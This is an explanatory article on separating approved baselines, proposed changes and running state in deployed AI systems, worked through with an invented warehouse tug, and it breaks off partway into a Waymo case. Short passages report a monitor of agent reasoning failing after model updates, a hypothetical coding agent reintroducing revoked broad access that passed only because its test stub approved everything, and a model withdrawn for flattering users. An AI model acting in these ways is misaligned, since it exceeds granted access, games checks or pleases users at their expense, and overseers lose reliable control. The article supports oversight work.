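# Keeping the approved baseline separate from proposed changes in operational AI systems

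## Baseline, proposal and running state: the terms and a worked example

An AI system in service, such as a customer service chatbot or a self-driving warehouse vehicle, runs with a particular model, instructions, limits and permissions. Someone with the authority has approved that combination. Once the system is in use, people keep finding reasons to change it. For example, operators complain about false alarms, or a supplier releases a newer model. Configuration management is the discipline of tracking what someone has approved, what changes people have requested since, and what the system is actually running. Engineers developed it for missiles and spacecraft, long before anyone applied it to AI.

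A line in a record that reads "braking threshold 0.70" could be a value a safety engineer approved last year, a change the night shift proposed, or a reading a technician took from the vehicle this morning. Unless the record distinguishes them, a later reader has to guess which it is, and that guess may determine how a vehicle brakes.

### What a configuration contains

The configuration of an AI system is everything that can be set and that affects what the system does. It includes the model version, the prompts (written instructions that a language model receives along with the user's input), thresholds, the data the system retrieves information from, the tools it can use, its permissions and limits, and the surrounding software. ISO 10007 (ISO, 2017), a guideline from the International Organization for Standardization, defines configuration more generally as the "interrelated functional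 and physical characteristics of a product or service", as defined in the documents for that product or service. For agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating other software, the survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists prompts, runtime images (the packaged software environments that agents run in), tools, permissions and approval policies.

Changing a threshold can affect an AI system's behavior in the same way as replacing its model weights, the numbers that training produces, so the reason for testing new weights also applies to a new threshold. The example used throughout is an invented driverless warehouse tug, a vehicle that tows carts. Its detector gives each camera frame a confidence *c*, between 0 and 1, that there is an obstacle ahead, and the tug brakes when *c* ≥ 0.60. If engineers retrain the detector and the new weights return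 a confidence 0.10 lower for every frame, the tug brakes when *c* − 0.10 ≥ 0.60, or *c* ≥ 0.70, where *c* is still the old detector's confidence. Keeping the old weights and raising the threshold to 0.70 would make the tug brake in exactly the same frames. The two changes have the same effect on braking even though retraining might take weeks and produces a new version number, while editing the threshold takes a few seconds in a settings file.

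Prompts are harder to reason about because no such formula connects an instruction to the model's behavior. Telling a customer-service model to "resolve complaints quickly" might change its tone or how often it grants refunds. Defaults cause a different problem. A default is the value that applies when nobody has chosen one, so a new default alters the system for every user who never touched the setting, and those users have done nothing that would prompt them to check it.

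Engineers divide the configuration into configuration items, each of which they identify and version separately. How finely to divide it is a matter of judgement, and teams can go too far. *AFSCM 375-1 in Retrospect* (Bashaw and Gardella, 1967) describes a US Air Force programme that made a separate item of nearly every "black box" in an electronic system and began with 115 items. The project office had to review, correct and approve a specification for each one, and most also needed their own design reviews. The paperwork overwhelmed the small staff until the office began to treat a "design package" of several boxes as one item. An AI team could make the same mistake by versioning each sentence of a prompt. A workable rule is to give a separate version to anything that people can change on its own and that affects behaviour, such as the tug's braking threshold.

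### The terms

A **baseline** is a complete configuration, fixed at exact versions, that an authorised person has approved for a stated use. "The latest detector model" cannot be part of a baseline because its content changes whenever the supplier publishes an update. *MIL-HDBK-61A*, a US defence handbook from 2001, similarly requires documents "each of a specific revision". A revision is a fixed version of an item or a proposal, and any edit creates a new revision. The use must be stated because one organisation can have several baselines in force at once. For example, the *EIA649C Configuration Management Standard* (2019), from the engineering standards body SAE International, allows for the same product to have approved configurations in manufacture, operation and disposal at the same time.

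Completeness is probably the hardest part to achieve for AI. According to *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026), platforms for running AI applications generally attach their records to individual items such as prompts, evaluations or deployments, and lack a single representation of the whole configuration. The paper proposes its own model to fill that gap, so its assessment may be biased. But the concern is understandable, because a team can have a perfect history of its prompts and still not know which model and tools each prompt ran with.

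A **proposal** is a written change to a named baseline, and it cannot be used in service until the responsible person approves it. It has to name the baseline because the result of "raise the threshold by 0.10" depends on the starting value. NASA likewise uses the current approved baseline as the basis for the next change.

The **running state** is the configuration the live system is using. An unapproved difference between the running state and the baseline is configuration drift.

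**Field evidence** is what people and instruments observe in service: logs, incidents, complaints, measurements, and overrides (occasions when a person took control from the system). It does not include suggestions about what to change. For example, an observation that the tug stopped for nothing on Tuesday is field evidence, but a proposal to raise the threshold in response is a suggestion, which may be a bad idea even if the observation is true.

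The **operating record** is the lasting account of the baseline, proposals and running state, together with the tests and decisions on each proposal. ISO 10007 implies some separation between these. It uses the term "status accounting" for recording and reporting configuration information, the status of proposed changes, and how far the organisation has implemented the approved ones. A record that holds only one value per setting cannot do this.

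### What goes wrong when they share one entry

Imagine that the warehouse keeps a spreadsheet with a row for the tug's braking threshold and a single cell for the value.

An operator tired of false stops types 0.70 into the cell and adds the comment "better?" A month later, someone copies the sheet and the comment is lost. A technician restoring the tug's settings after a repair finds 0.70 and loads it. The tug now brakes according to a suggested value that nobody decided to adopt, even though everyone acted in good faith.

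Suppose instead that the right person did approve 0.70. The new value has still overwritten the approved 0.60. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* gives two reasons why this is a problem. Maintainers lose the baseline they would need to restore if the change fails, and they can no longer tell which configuration produced a given result. If the tug had a near miss in March, an investigator would want to know whether it was braking at 0.60 or 0.70 that day, but the spreadsheet contains only the current value.

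The live system may also differ from its documentation. The cell may hold 0.60 while the tug runs at 0.65, because a technician tried that value during a test and forgot to restore it. With AI, the difference can also come from outside the organisation. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that when a provider releases a new version of a language model, the release is not a change event for the organisation that uses the model, so its ordinary change control does not catch it. The paper considers a monitor that compares an agent's reasoning with a reference drawn up under the old model. After the update, that comparison may produce false alarms or, worse, a false sense that the monitor still works. The paper proposes suspending the agent at once, discarding the reference, and reinstating the agent only after a fresh validation. This looks burdensome for an agent that drafts routine emails,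 but it is easier to justify for one that moves money or machinery.

To detect drift, someone or something has to read the settings from the live system, because the paperwork alone can't show it. *RIVA* (2026) describes this check for cloud computing, where engineers write the intended set-up of their servers as code. AI agents query the properties of the deployed resources and compare them with that code. For a single tug, a technician can connect a cable and make the same comparison.

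### Where the practice comes from

Configuration management grew out of the American missile programmes of the 1950s. Early missiles often exploded or failed, and Johnson's *The Secret of Apollo* traces change control and configuration management to the investigations that followed. According to GlobalSpec's *Engineering and Technology Management Tools and Applications*, one recurring problem was poor documentation of engineers' changes to prototypes. The US Air Force issued a configuration management manual, AFSCM 375-1, in 1962. Bashaw and Gardella record that its 1964 edition established "baseline management", with separate baselines for programme requirements, design requirements and the finished product. Brigadier General Samuel Phillips brought the Air Force's configuration control into the Apollo programme, which, according to NASA (2013), faced growing cost pressures. The industry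 standards ISO 10007 and EIA-649 followed in 1995 and 1998.

Both standards build on four activities and add planning as a fifth. Identification means choosing the configuration items, giving each a name and a version, and fixing the baseline. Change control takes a change from the first statement of need through evaluation and decision to implementation. Status accounting records the current status of each item and change. An audit compares the actual system with its documents, so it is the activity that finds the tug running at 0.65.

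These documents are not binding by themselves. ISO 10007 is a guidance standard that ISO confirmed in 2023 and has since marked for revision. The Department of Defense (2020) offers its current handbook, MIL-HDBK-61B, for guidance only. SAE explains that a customer can make the principles of EIA-649 binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract. An organisation that runs an AI system therefore has to decide how strictly to apply these documents, unless a contract or regulator sets the requirements.

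### The four gates

A gate is a decision point with its own question and evidence, a responsible person and a recorded result. A proposal has to pass four gates, which are separate because each can catch errors that the others miss.

1. Impact analysis works out by reasoning what the change touches and which hazards it alters.
2. Simulation runs the changed configuration on recorded or modelled conditions, without control of the live system.
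3. Independent verification checks the change against criteria fixed beforehand, using people and data that did not shape the proposal.
4. Human approval is the decision by an authorised person to accept the change, refuse it or send it back.

This order differs slightly from the older standards. ISO 10007 places verification after the decision, alongside implementation. The gates also require testing before the decision. This is practical for AI because a team can often run a changed threshold or prompt on recorded data without building anything.

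A trial release is an approved, time-limited use of a proposal on part of the system while the old baseline stays in force. Rollback means returning the running state to an earlier baseline. Advance approval means approving a bounded kind of change, and the tests each instance must pass, before any instance exists.

### The tug, and a suggestion

The tug runs baseline B12. The numbers, like the vehicle, are invented.

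| Item in B12 | Approved value |
|---|---|
| Detector model | 4.1 |
| Braking threshold | 0.60 |
| Speed cap | 10 km/h |

With a threshold of 0.60, the tug brakes when the detector reports an obstacle with at least 60% confidence. B12 also specifies every other configurable item, such as the camera software, but only these three matter in the example.

Over 2,000 operating hours, the tug stopped 180 times because the detector reported an obstacle. Reviewers judged 126 of these stops (70%) false, meaning that nothing in the way called for braking, and the other 54 genuine. The tug therefore made a false stop about every 16 hours. The warehouse staff, who have to deal with the halted vehicle each time, suggest raising the threshold to 0.70.

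The suggestion is sensible. A higher threshold can only reduce the number of frames in which the tug brakes, and many of the false stops may have come from detections that barely reached 0.60. But the totals do not show how many of the 54 genuine stops also came from detections between 0.60 and 0.70, where the tug would have kept moving under the higher threshold. They also exclude obstacles that the detector scored below 0.60, since those never caused a stop to review.

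The shift supervisor makes two entries in the operating record. The first records the field evidence of 2,000 hours on B12 and 180 stops, 126 of them false on review. The second records the suggestion, with the name of the person who made it, the baseline it refers to, the proposed change from 0.60 to 0.70, and a status that does not authorize its use. She leaves the entry for B12 unchanged. Then she reads the threshold from the tug itself and finds the approved value of 0.60, and the tug goes back to work with that setting.

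## Laying out the record so that a proposal cannot be mistaken for a baseline

The shift supervisor was careful to keep the suggested threshold out of the entry for B12, but the next person may be in a hurry. A well-designed record makes it hard to mistake a suggested value for an approved one by keeping them in different tables. The software moves a value into the approved table only after an authorised person has recorded a decision to approve it.

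### Five registers

One workable design has five registers. A register is a table that holds a single kind of entry.

| Register | What one entry describes | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines | A complete approved configuration | Number; stated use; every configuration item at its exact revision; the decision that created it; dates in force |
| Proposals | One revision of a suggested change | Number and revision; author; the baseline it would alter; old and new value of each item; reason; supporting field evidence; open questions; status |
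| Running states | One reading of a live system | Unit; time; method of reading; value found for each item |
| Field evidence | An observation, or a set of them | What happened; unit and period; running state at the time; who or what recorded it; any later review |
| Decisions | One decision by an authorised person | Proposal revision; outcome; the person and their authority; reasons; test results relied on; conditions and end date; resulting baseline, if any |

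The proposals register stores the old value as well as the new one, even though the old value is also in the baseline, because the repetition makes it easy to check that the author started from the correct value. If a proposal reads "from 0.60 to 0.70" but the baseline it names has 0.65, the author either looked at the wrong baseline or misread the value.

Field evidence describes the running state, which can drift from the approved baseline. If the tug ran at 0.65 for two weeks, the false stops from those weeks are evidence about 0.65, even though the baseline, B12, has 0.60.

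Each test result has its own entry, attached to the proposal revision that was tested. The entry records the test, the version of the test data, the result, who ran the test and when. An engineer can then add a result without editing the proposal.

A team can build all of this from ordinary database tables. In *Position*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) propose a shared, versioned record of a software project's commitments, for teams in which people and AI agents both write code. They describe the record as a graph but note that a plain ledger, or version control combined with automated tests, could hold the same information. The baselines register is the part a team is least likely to find ready-made, since none of the five platforms compared in *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* has fixed baselines built in.

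The registers should cover everything in service and be kept after it is retired. CMS's *Full Life-Cycle Configuration Management* (2026), guidance from the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, puts all items of a system in operation in a baseline and under change control. It adds that archival laws may still apply to these items after the agency shuts the system down.

### The tug's entries

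The entry for B12 in the baselines register looks like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | B12 |
| Stated use | Towing carts inside the warehouse |
| Items | Detector model 4.1; braking threshold 0.60; speed cap 10 km/h; camera software and all other items, each at a listed revision |
| Created by | Decision D12 |
| Status | In force |

The operator's suggestion becomes revision 1 of proposal P31, in the proposals register.

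| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | P31, revision 1 |
| Author | A warehouse operator; entered by the shift supervisor |
| Baseline it would alter | B12 |
| Change | Braking threshold, from 0.60 to 0.70 |
| Reason | Frequent false stops |
| Field evidence | E204: 180 stops in 2,000 hours, 126 of them false on review |
| Effect on genuine stops | Not assessed |
| Test results | None |
| Status | Draft |

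The supervisor writes "not assessed" because a later reader could take an empty cell to mean that the change has no effect on genuine stops.

She also has to justify attributing all 2,000 hours to B12. Her reading of 0.60 shows the setting only on the day she took it, and someone could have changed the threshold and changed it back in the meantime. The tug's log of settings changes has no entries for that period, so she attaches the log to E204.

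The tool that technicians use to restore settings should read only from the baselines register. Without access to the proposals register, it can't load a value from P31, even if a tired technician makes a mistake.

### Rules for the software to enforce

1. Nobody can change a revision. Any edit creates a new one.
2. A baseline lists exact revisions.
3. A proposal names the baseline it would alter.
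4. A test result applies to one revision and lapses when someone edits that revision.
5. Field evidence can lead someone to open a proposal, but it cannot edit a baseline.
6. Only a recorded decision creates a baseline.

Software can use a digest, a short string computed from a file's contents, to check that no one has broken the rule against changing revisions. Changing even one character of the file produces a different digest, so if a newly computed digest doesn't match the stored one, someone has altered the revision.

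People will most want to bend the rule about lapsed test results. Suppose an engineer tests P31 at 0.70 and a colleague then edits it to 0.72, which seems close enough. The old result is still accurate for 0.70 and stays in the record as a test of that value. But nobody has looked at the frames that score between 0.70 and 0.72, where the edited version would let the tug keep moving. The rule is more irritating when the edit only corrects a spelling mistake in the reason, so a reviewer can then confirm that the proposed values are identical and attach the old result to the new revision. This takes a minute and leaves a note of who did it.

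The rule about field evidence matters most for automated monitoring. Monitoring software needs permission to write to the field evidence and running state registers, and it should have no permission to write to the baselines register. (An agent that stores memories as it works does change part of its own configuration in use, so it needs further rules.)

To enforce the last rule, the software should save the decision and the new baseline in a single step that succeeds or fails as a whole. Otherwise a crash halfway through could leave a baseline without a recorded decision. Consensus Control, the review software that Wang and colleagues built, works this way. But it does not deploy anything, so a reader cannot tell from a saved baseline whether the live system has received it.

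### Allowed changes of status

Each revision of a proposal has a status. The table lists the permitted changes, and the software should block any others.

| From | To | Who makes the change | What they must record |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Draft | Anyone with access | The baseline and the exact change |
| Draft | Under review | Author | All required fields |
| Under review | Returned | Approver | What the author needs to fix |
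| Draft, under review or returned | Superseded | Author | The revision that replaces it |
| Draft, under review or returned | Withdrawn | Author | A reason |
| Under review or approved for trial | Rejected | Approver | A decision with reasons |
| Under review | Approved for trial | Approver | A decision with limits and an end date |
| Under review or approved for trial | Adopted | Approver | A decision and the number of the new baseline |

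A baseline needs only two statuses, in force and replaced, and it takes a recorded decision to move it between them.

Filing rejected, withdrawn and superseded revisions together as "closed" would lose information that a later reader needs, even though none of them is authorized to run. If someone suggests 0.70 again next year, it matters whether a safety engineer rejected it for a reason that still holds or the operator withdrew it after changing jobs. If a revision was superseded, the reader should look at its replacement.

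A revision that reaches any of these three statuses stays there. Anyone who wants to revive a rejected idea has to file a new revision, which begins as a draft with no test results. No one can move a revision directly from draft to adopted, not even the person with authority to approve it.

### The states in Agentic Configuration Management

*Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, an August 2026 preprint by an author at the consultancy PwC, describes a more elaborate scheme. The paper has not been peer reviewed. Every revision of an item moves through the stages Draft, Validated, Approved, Released, Deprecated and Archived. A revision can only move forward, and each move requires an explicit decision.

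The lifecycle has no state for rejected, withdrawn or superseded revisions. A rejected draft would presumably remain a draft or go to the archive, and either way its status would not show that it had been rejected. The model stores which revision replaced which, so a reader could work out that a revision was superseded. But a team that adopted the lifecycle as it stands would need to add rejected and withdrawn states.

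Its more useful idea is to keep four other judgments separate from the lifecycle.

| State | Values | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Undefined, Valid, Warning, Invalid | Whether the revision itself passes its checks |
| Assurance | Unassessed, Partial, Satisfied | How much of the required evidence exists |
| Impact | None, Local, Propagated | Whether a change has affected it, directly or through something it depends on |
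| Eligibility | Blocked, Restricted, Eligible | Whether the organisation may use it |

Suppose engineers run every required test on P31 and the tug hits the test obstacle. Assurance is Satisfied because the evidence is complete, but quality is Invalid. A single status such as "testing complete" would be accurate, but it could lead a busy approver to think that the proposal had passed. The impact state also avoids a false conclusion. When someone changes a prompt, the agent that uses it becomes Propagated, which means that people need to reassess the agent, not that it has failed.

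Software calculates eligibility from the lifecycle, quality, assurance and impact states. These have six, four, three and three possible values, which gives 216 combinations, and the paper leaves each organisation to decide which are Blocked, Restricted or Eligible. Many of these decisions are easy. An organisation would probably block all 36 combinations that include Draft, for instance. Most of the scheme's safety depends on harder decisions, such as how to treat a Released revision with Valid quality and Satisfied assurance whose impact has just become Propagated because something it depends on changed. Blocking it stops a working service, but leaving it Eligible means running it with the changed dependency before anyone has reassessed the two together.

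The model also separates configurations from what happens when they run. Each running agent has its own state, such as Running, Waiting or Failed, and a link to the exact revision it came from. If the agent crashes, its state becomes Failed and the revision doesn't change. The paper argues for this separation on the grounds that language models give different outputs on different runs. If observations from a run could change the configuration, two runs of the same approved configuration could produce different configurations, and nobody could reproduce the judgment behind the approval.

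The evaluation consists mainly of 27 scenarios, which the author ran on three software frameworks for building agents. The scenarios include attempts to change a released baseline and to reuse evidence from a different revision. All 379 underlying tests passed, but the author wrote the scenarios and expected outcomes in the same study as the model, so the passes mainly show that the software follows its own specification. Two scenarios at first revealed a mismatch between the specification and the software, and the author then refined the model's rules. In nine further cases, the author measured how the effects of a change spread through an 11-item configuration.

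The paper acknowledges that its evaluation did not include an industrial system or people doing their ordinary work. It offers a helpful vocabulary, but no evidence yet that teams who use it confuse proposals with baselines less often.

### Separate documents for the proposal and the decision

Wang and colleagues put a proposed change and the decision on it in separate documents. The proposal package contains the version of the project it starts from, the chosen interpretation of the original request, the parts affected, the predicted changes, the evidence required, and any conflicts or unresolved questions. The decision record contains the outcome, the person who decided and their authority, the policy they applied, and their reasons.

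Both documents have a field for waivers, which are authorised exceptions to a requirement. The package lists the waivers the author wants, and the decision record lists those the approver granted, with their scope and expiry date. Without separate fields, someone could later mistake a request to skip a test for permission to skip it.

The package keeps the chosen interpretation because a short request can have several reasonable meanings. In an invented example from the paper, a team asks its coding agents to make slow tools "asynchronous" without breaking existing assistants. One agent returns a job number immediately, another keeps the old waiting behaviour behind a new kind of function call, and a third expects a message when the job finishes. Each version passes its own tests, but the three don't work together. If the record contains only the code, a later reader can't tell which meaning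 the team chose, or whether anyone made a choice.

The review software enforces some of these requirements. In one recorded review of a quiz application, nobody had run the tests and three required pieces of evidence were missing. The software disabled the approval button but still let the reviewer reject the change or request an update. This seems right, since a reviewer shouldn't have to wait for a full set of tests to turn down a bad idea.

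The paper also reports a small study in which ten experienced developers and researchers judged two proposed changes, neither of which was ready for approval. They saw the same facts in three text layouts: loose fragments, a ledger, and a ledger with extra links. Under the study's scoring, they gave 18 correct answers out of 20 with the fragments and 20 out of 20 with each ledger. Both misses came from one participant, who marked the evidence "adequate" because it was enough to reject the proposal, whereas the form meant adequate for approval. That participant still correctly asked for repairs both times.

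With scores this close to the maximum, the study can't show that a ledger leads to better decisions than loose fragments. It also didn't test whether separate documents stop people from mistaking a proposal for an approved state. The participant's misreading suggests that asking "Is there enough evidence to approve?" instead of "Is the evidence adequate?" would improve any such form.

### Two proposals against the same baseline

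Suppose that, while P31 is under review, an engineer files P32, which would replace detector 4.1 with version 4.2. The new detector is better in some respects, but its confidence is 0.05 lower for every frame. Both proposals name B12, and both pass their tests. The approver adopts P32 first.

P31 changes the threshold and P32 changes the detector. The two changes conflict in the braking rule, but software that looks only for two edits to the same item misses this. If *c* is the confidence that the old detector would give, then with both changes the tug brakes when *c* − 0.05 ≥ 0.70, or *c* ≥ 0.75.

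| Configuration | The tug brakes when |
|---|---|
| B12 | *c* ≥ 0.60 |
| B12 with P31 only | *c* ≥ 0.70 |
| B12 with P32 only | *c* ≥ 0.65 |
| B12 with both | *c* ≥ 0.75 |

The tug braked for an obstacle with *c* = 0.72 in the tests of P31 and again in the tests of P32. With both changes in service, it would keep moving. Both sets of tests were correct, but nobody tested the two changes together.

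If P31 were stored as a full copy of the configuration, it would include detector 4.1, which was the approved version when the operator made the suggestion. Adopting P31 would then bring back the old detector without anyone having decided to.

To prevent this, the software checks at the moment of decision whether the baseline named in the proposal is still in force, and blocks adoption if it is not. Wang and colleagues require the proposal's author either to rebase it, which means rewriting it against the current version, or to compare it with what has changed. In the tug's case, the approver returns revision 1 of P31, and the engineer who rebases it notices that a threshold of 0.65 is now enough. With the new detector, *c* − 0.05 ≥ 0.65 gives *c* ≥ 0.70, the braking behaviour the operator originally asked for. Revision 2 still needs its own tests.

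This check can create a lot of repeated work. If ten proposals start from the same baseline and the approver adopts them one at a time, the first adoption makes nine outdated, the second makes the remaining eight outdated again, and so on. The total is 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 rebases, each with tests to repeat. A team can reduce this number by combining proposals and testing them together. It can also let a reviewer record that a change does not affect earlier results, although the two tug proposals show that editing different items is a poor reason to conclude this.

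An outdated starting point can also undo a safety decision. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical platform that has replaced its agents' workspace-wide access with access for one task at a time. A coding agent working from an old copy of the project adds a new connection that uses the old, broad access. Its tests pass because the stand-in for the access system approves every request. A reviewer who looks only at the new code and its test results has little reason to object.

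### Comparing the running state with the baseline

To detect drift, a technician or a program reads every item from the live system, compares it with the baseline in force for that unit, and checks for any decision that allows a trial on the unit. Any difference from the baseline that such a decision doesn't allow is drift. The check for trials is necessary because a threshold of 0.70 would be correct on a tug with an approved trial of P31 but would be drift on a tug without one.

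The comparison has to run in both directions. A program that checks each item in the baseline against the live system will find a changed threshold, but it will miss an extra tool that someone has given to an agent, because the baseline has no row for it. The program must also list everything in the live system and look for each item in the baseline.

How often to check depends on how long the organisation can tolerate not knowing that a setting has changed. If the warehouse reads the tug's settings before every eight-hour shift, an altered threshold can go unnoticed for at most one shift. With a monthly check, it could affect up to a month of driving, and the organisation could not be sure which settings applied when that month's field evidence was collected.

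When a check finds drift, the worst response is to edit the baseline to match the live system, because that turns an unapproved setting into an approved one without a decision. The usual response is to restore the baseline, but it helps to know why the value changed before doing so. A technician may have lowered the braking threshold because a scratched lens was making the detector less confident, and restoring 0.60 would then make the tug less safe. The warehouse can take the tug out of service while it investigates. If the altered value turns out to be better, someone can propose it as a change to the baseline.

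Software for this is still immature in at least one published design. The scenarios in *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* include an authorised change to a running system, an undeclared change, and a prompt that no longer matches its baseline. All three passed with what the paper calls a deviation from the original plan. In the prompt scenario, the software reports the mismatch separately from its main drift state, so a team that set an alarm on the drift state alone could miss a changed prompt.

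Poor configuration data also makes later changes slower. Shefa and Topcu (2025), in *What is the Return on Investment of Digital Engineering for Complex Systems*, studied a US Navy team that prepares design changes for equipment already in service. They identified four recurring causes of delay: a lack of up-to-date configuration data, manual exchange of information, incomplete or conflicting requirements, and missing models of how the equipment operates over its life. In their simulation, a hypothetical, fully digital version of the process cut the median project time by 50.1%. That figure covers the whole transformation, so it doesn't show how much time better configuration data would save by itself. The study also covers only one team, whose equipment is very different from a chatbot. Still, the problem probably affects AI systems too, because anyone designing a change has to find out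 what is currently running before they can work out what the change will do.

### Supplier model names that point to new versions

A system can drift from its baseline even when none of its settings change. Suppliers of hosted models, which run on the supplier's own servers, often let customers select a model by a short name and can later assign that name to a different version. The customer's settings file can then contain the same name in March and April even though the model has changed, and a check that compares names will find no difference.

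The baseline should contain the supplier's most specific version name rather than a short name, even if the short name includes a number. "Detector-4", for example, could refer to 4.1 today and 4.2 next week. If the supplier's responses include the exact version that produced them, the running state register should store that version as well as the name requested.

A team can compute the digest of a model file it holds, but it doesn't receive the files of a hosted model, so it relies on the supplier not to change the model behind a specific name. To check for changes, the team can send the model a fixed set of test inputs at regular intervals and compare the answers with those recorded at approval. If a new version would answer a share *p* of typical inputs differently, the chance that *n* test inputs include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a change that affects 2% of inputs,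 50 test inputs would reveal it 64% of the time and 150 would reveal it 95% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the same model always gives the same answer to the same input, which is reasonable for many detectors but often false for language models. With language models, the team has to compare rates. Suppose a customer service model granted refunds in 30 of 100 test conversations at approval and grants them in 45 of 100 today. If nothing had changed, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. That is good reason to investigate, but it isn't proof. A team that ran the test daily and treated every such gap as proof would have a false alarm about once a month. Repeating the test with new runs before acting would prevent most of these false alarms.

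If the model has changed, the team may be unable to reverse the drift, because the supplier may no longer offer the old version. The baseline would then describe a configuration that nobody can run. When a supplier announces that it will retire a version, someone should therefore open a proposal straight away, while the team can still run the old and new versions side by side.

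## Turning field evidence into a written proposal

Revision 1 of P31 contains a complaint and a suggested number. The second proposal, P32, was only a supposition, so B12 is still in force and P31 is the only proposal open against it. Before anyone tests P31, the warehouse needs to know whether the false stops happened under B12, how often they happen, and whether the threshold causes them.

### From an observation to a draft

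The shift supervisor starts by saving the raw observations: the camera recordings, the detector's confidence, the times, and the tug's running state. She should do this promptly, because many systems overwrite their logs and nobody can re-examine a summary such as "lots of false stops". The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's letter to the robotaxi company Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), is a good guide to what to keep. The agency asks for the time and location of each incident, the software version in enough detail to tell individual updates apart, and video from at least 30 seconds before a possible traffic violation until at least 30 seconds after it.

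Next she checks for drift, which the settings log has already ruled out here. If the tug had been running at 0.50, the fix would have been to restore 0.60, with no proposal needed.

She then separates what people saw from what they think caused it. The staff saw a tug standing still in an empty aisle, and a threshold set too low is one possible explanation. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI used to run online services, recommends keeping observed facts, each tied to a source and a time, separate from inferences. In one of its examples, a new release of a payment service never clears old objects from memory. Payments slow down, and the checkout system retries them, which adds traffic and slows them further. An engineer who sees only the slow payments might restart the service, which helps for a while but leaves the faulty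 release running.

Even the word "false" is partly an inference. Reviewers watched each recording and saw nothing worth braking for, but they could have overlooked a forklift in a dark corner of the picture.

The count also needs a denominator, the number of opportunities for the error to occur. The tug made 126 false stops in 2,000 hours, or 63 per 1,000 hours. A second tug with 20 false stops in 200 hours would have a lower count but a worse rate, 100 per 1,000 hours. Operating hours work reasonably well as the denominator for false stops. For failures to detect people, the denominator is the number of times someone crossed in front of the tug, which nobody at the warehouse counts.

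Finally, the supervisor lists other explanations, because several causes would lead to the same complaint.

| Possible cause | What the records would show | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold too low | Many false stops with confidence just above 0.60, all over the site | Higher threshold |
| Dirty lens | False stops that build up over weeks and drop after cleaning | Regular cleaning |
| Reflective rack | False stops concentrated in one aisle | Cover the rack |
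| Busier warehouse | More genuine stops in the same weeks | Possibly none |

She can check most of these in an afternoon by sorting the stops by date and place. If 90 of the 126 had happened beside one shiny rack, putting matt tape on it might have prevented most of them without making the tug any less likely to brake for a person. If she finds no such pattern, the threshold is the leading explanation, although she hasn't proved it, and she can write the proposal.

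### The fields of a change request

For the form itself, CMS's *Configuration Management Processes* is a useful model. At a minimum, the agency's change requests contain:

- the requester
- the item to be changed
- the class of change, such as normal or emergency
- a description with reasons
- the affected baseline
- an analysis of the impact
- the "historical resolution", presumably how people settled earlier requests
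- the approval or disapproval
- the state of the change
- the date closed

CMS puts the approval on the same form as the request, whereas the warehouse keeps it in the decisions register.

These fields make it easy to trace who asked for what. But they don't require the author to predict anything, so a request can be complete and still impossible to prove wrong. Three more fields fix this: the expected effect, a result that would refute it, and an acceptance criterion set before testing. The supervisor adds them to P31, which makes it revision 2.

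| Field | P31, revision 2 |
|---|---|
| Requester | A warehouse operator; written up by the shift supervisor |
| Affected baseline | B12 |
| Item and change | Braking threshold, from 0.60 to 0.70 |
| Class | Normal |
| Reason and evidence | Frequent false stops; E204 |
| Other explanations | Lens, reflections and traffic checked; no pattern found |
| Earlier requests | None |
| Impact | Not assessed |
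| Expected effect | False stops fall by at least half, from 63 to 31 or fewer per 1,000 hours |
| Refuting result | More than 63 of the 126 false stops included a frame at 0.70 or above |
| Acceptance criterion | At most 1 missed person per 1,000 crossings |
| Status | Draft |

The refuting result follows from the braking rule. A false stop that included a frame at 0.70 or above would still happen under the new threshold. If more than 63 of the 126 false stops included such a frame, the change would remove fewer than half of them. An engineer can check this from the recordings before the tug moves.

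The safety acceptance criterion applies to every later test of the tug. A crossing is one occasion when a person walks into the path of the moving tug. A miss is a crossing in which the tug does not brake in time. Not every miss injures someone, since people can often step out of the way at 10 km/h, but the criterion doesn't rely on them doing so.

A safety engineer sets the limit, because an operator who is tired of false stops has a reason to prefer a loose one. She sets it before seeing any results. If a test had already found 3 misses per 1,000 crossings, someone would be tempted to argue that 5 was acceptable. The limit applies to the tug's total rate of misses, so B12 itself might fail it, which would be a more urgent problem for the warehouse than false stops.

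### Why field evidence cannot approve a change

The 2,000 hours of driving are a good reason to consider P31, but they cannot show that it is safe.

All 126 false stops are visible because each one halted a vehicle, left a log entry and inconvenienced someone. But a person whom the detector scored below 0.60 would not have caused a stop, so the log cannot show how many people the detector missed, if any.

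Raising the threshold reduces false stops, which appear in the log, but can only increase the number of missed people, which don't. The same argument could therefore be made again at 0.70, because the log would still show only the remaining false stops. A warehouse that relied on its log could go on to 0.80 and beyond, since each increase would look like an improvement.

Ceiling cameras would help because they record people whether or not the tug's detector detects them, but waiting for enough crossings would take too long. The tug made 54 genuine stops in 2,000 hours. Even if every stop was for a person, collecting 1,000 such stops would take about 37,000 hours, which is more than four years of continuous driving.

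The evidence also comes entirely from a tug running at 0.60. People who work beside a vehicle that stops very readily may get used to walking in front of it. If engineers then make it less cautious, that habit becomes more dangerous, and no amount of data from B12 would show this.

The timing of complaints can also mislead. Suppose the tug runs 250 hours a month, so it averages about 16 false stops a month. If the stops occur independently, the monthly count will typically vary by about 4 in either direction, and the worst of eight months, when people complain, will have 21 or 22. The following month will have about 16 on average, roughly a quarter fewer, even if nobody does anything. This is regression to the mean, but people will credit the drop to whatever the warehouse changed in between.

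Users also reward what pleases them. The staff would give high marks to a tug that never stopped unnecessarily, and might not notice it was unsafe until it hit someone. Customers may rate a chatbot highly because it granted a refund it should have refused. Similar ratings contributed to the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because the model had begun to flatter users.

### Waymo and the school buses

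In 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo changed its software, and more violations followed. Regulators, a school district and the company have published documents about the case, so we can examine how much the field evidence shows about the fix.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues a software release, which it deploys broadly in mid-September |
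| 22 September | First known event of the kind Waymo later recalled |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to deploy a fix outside the normal release schedule |
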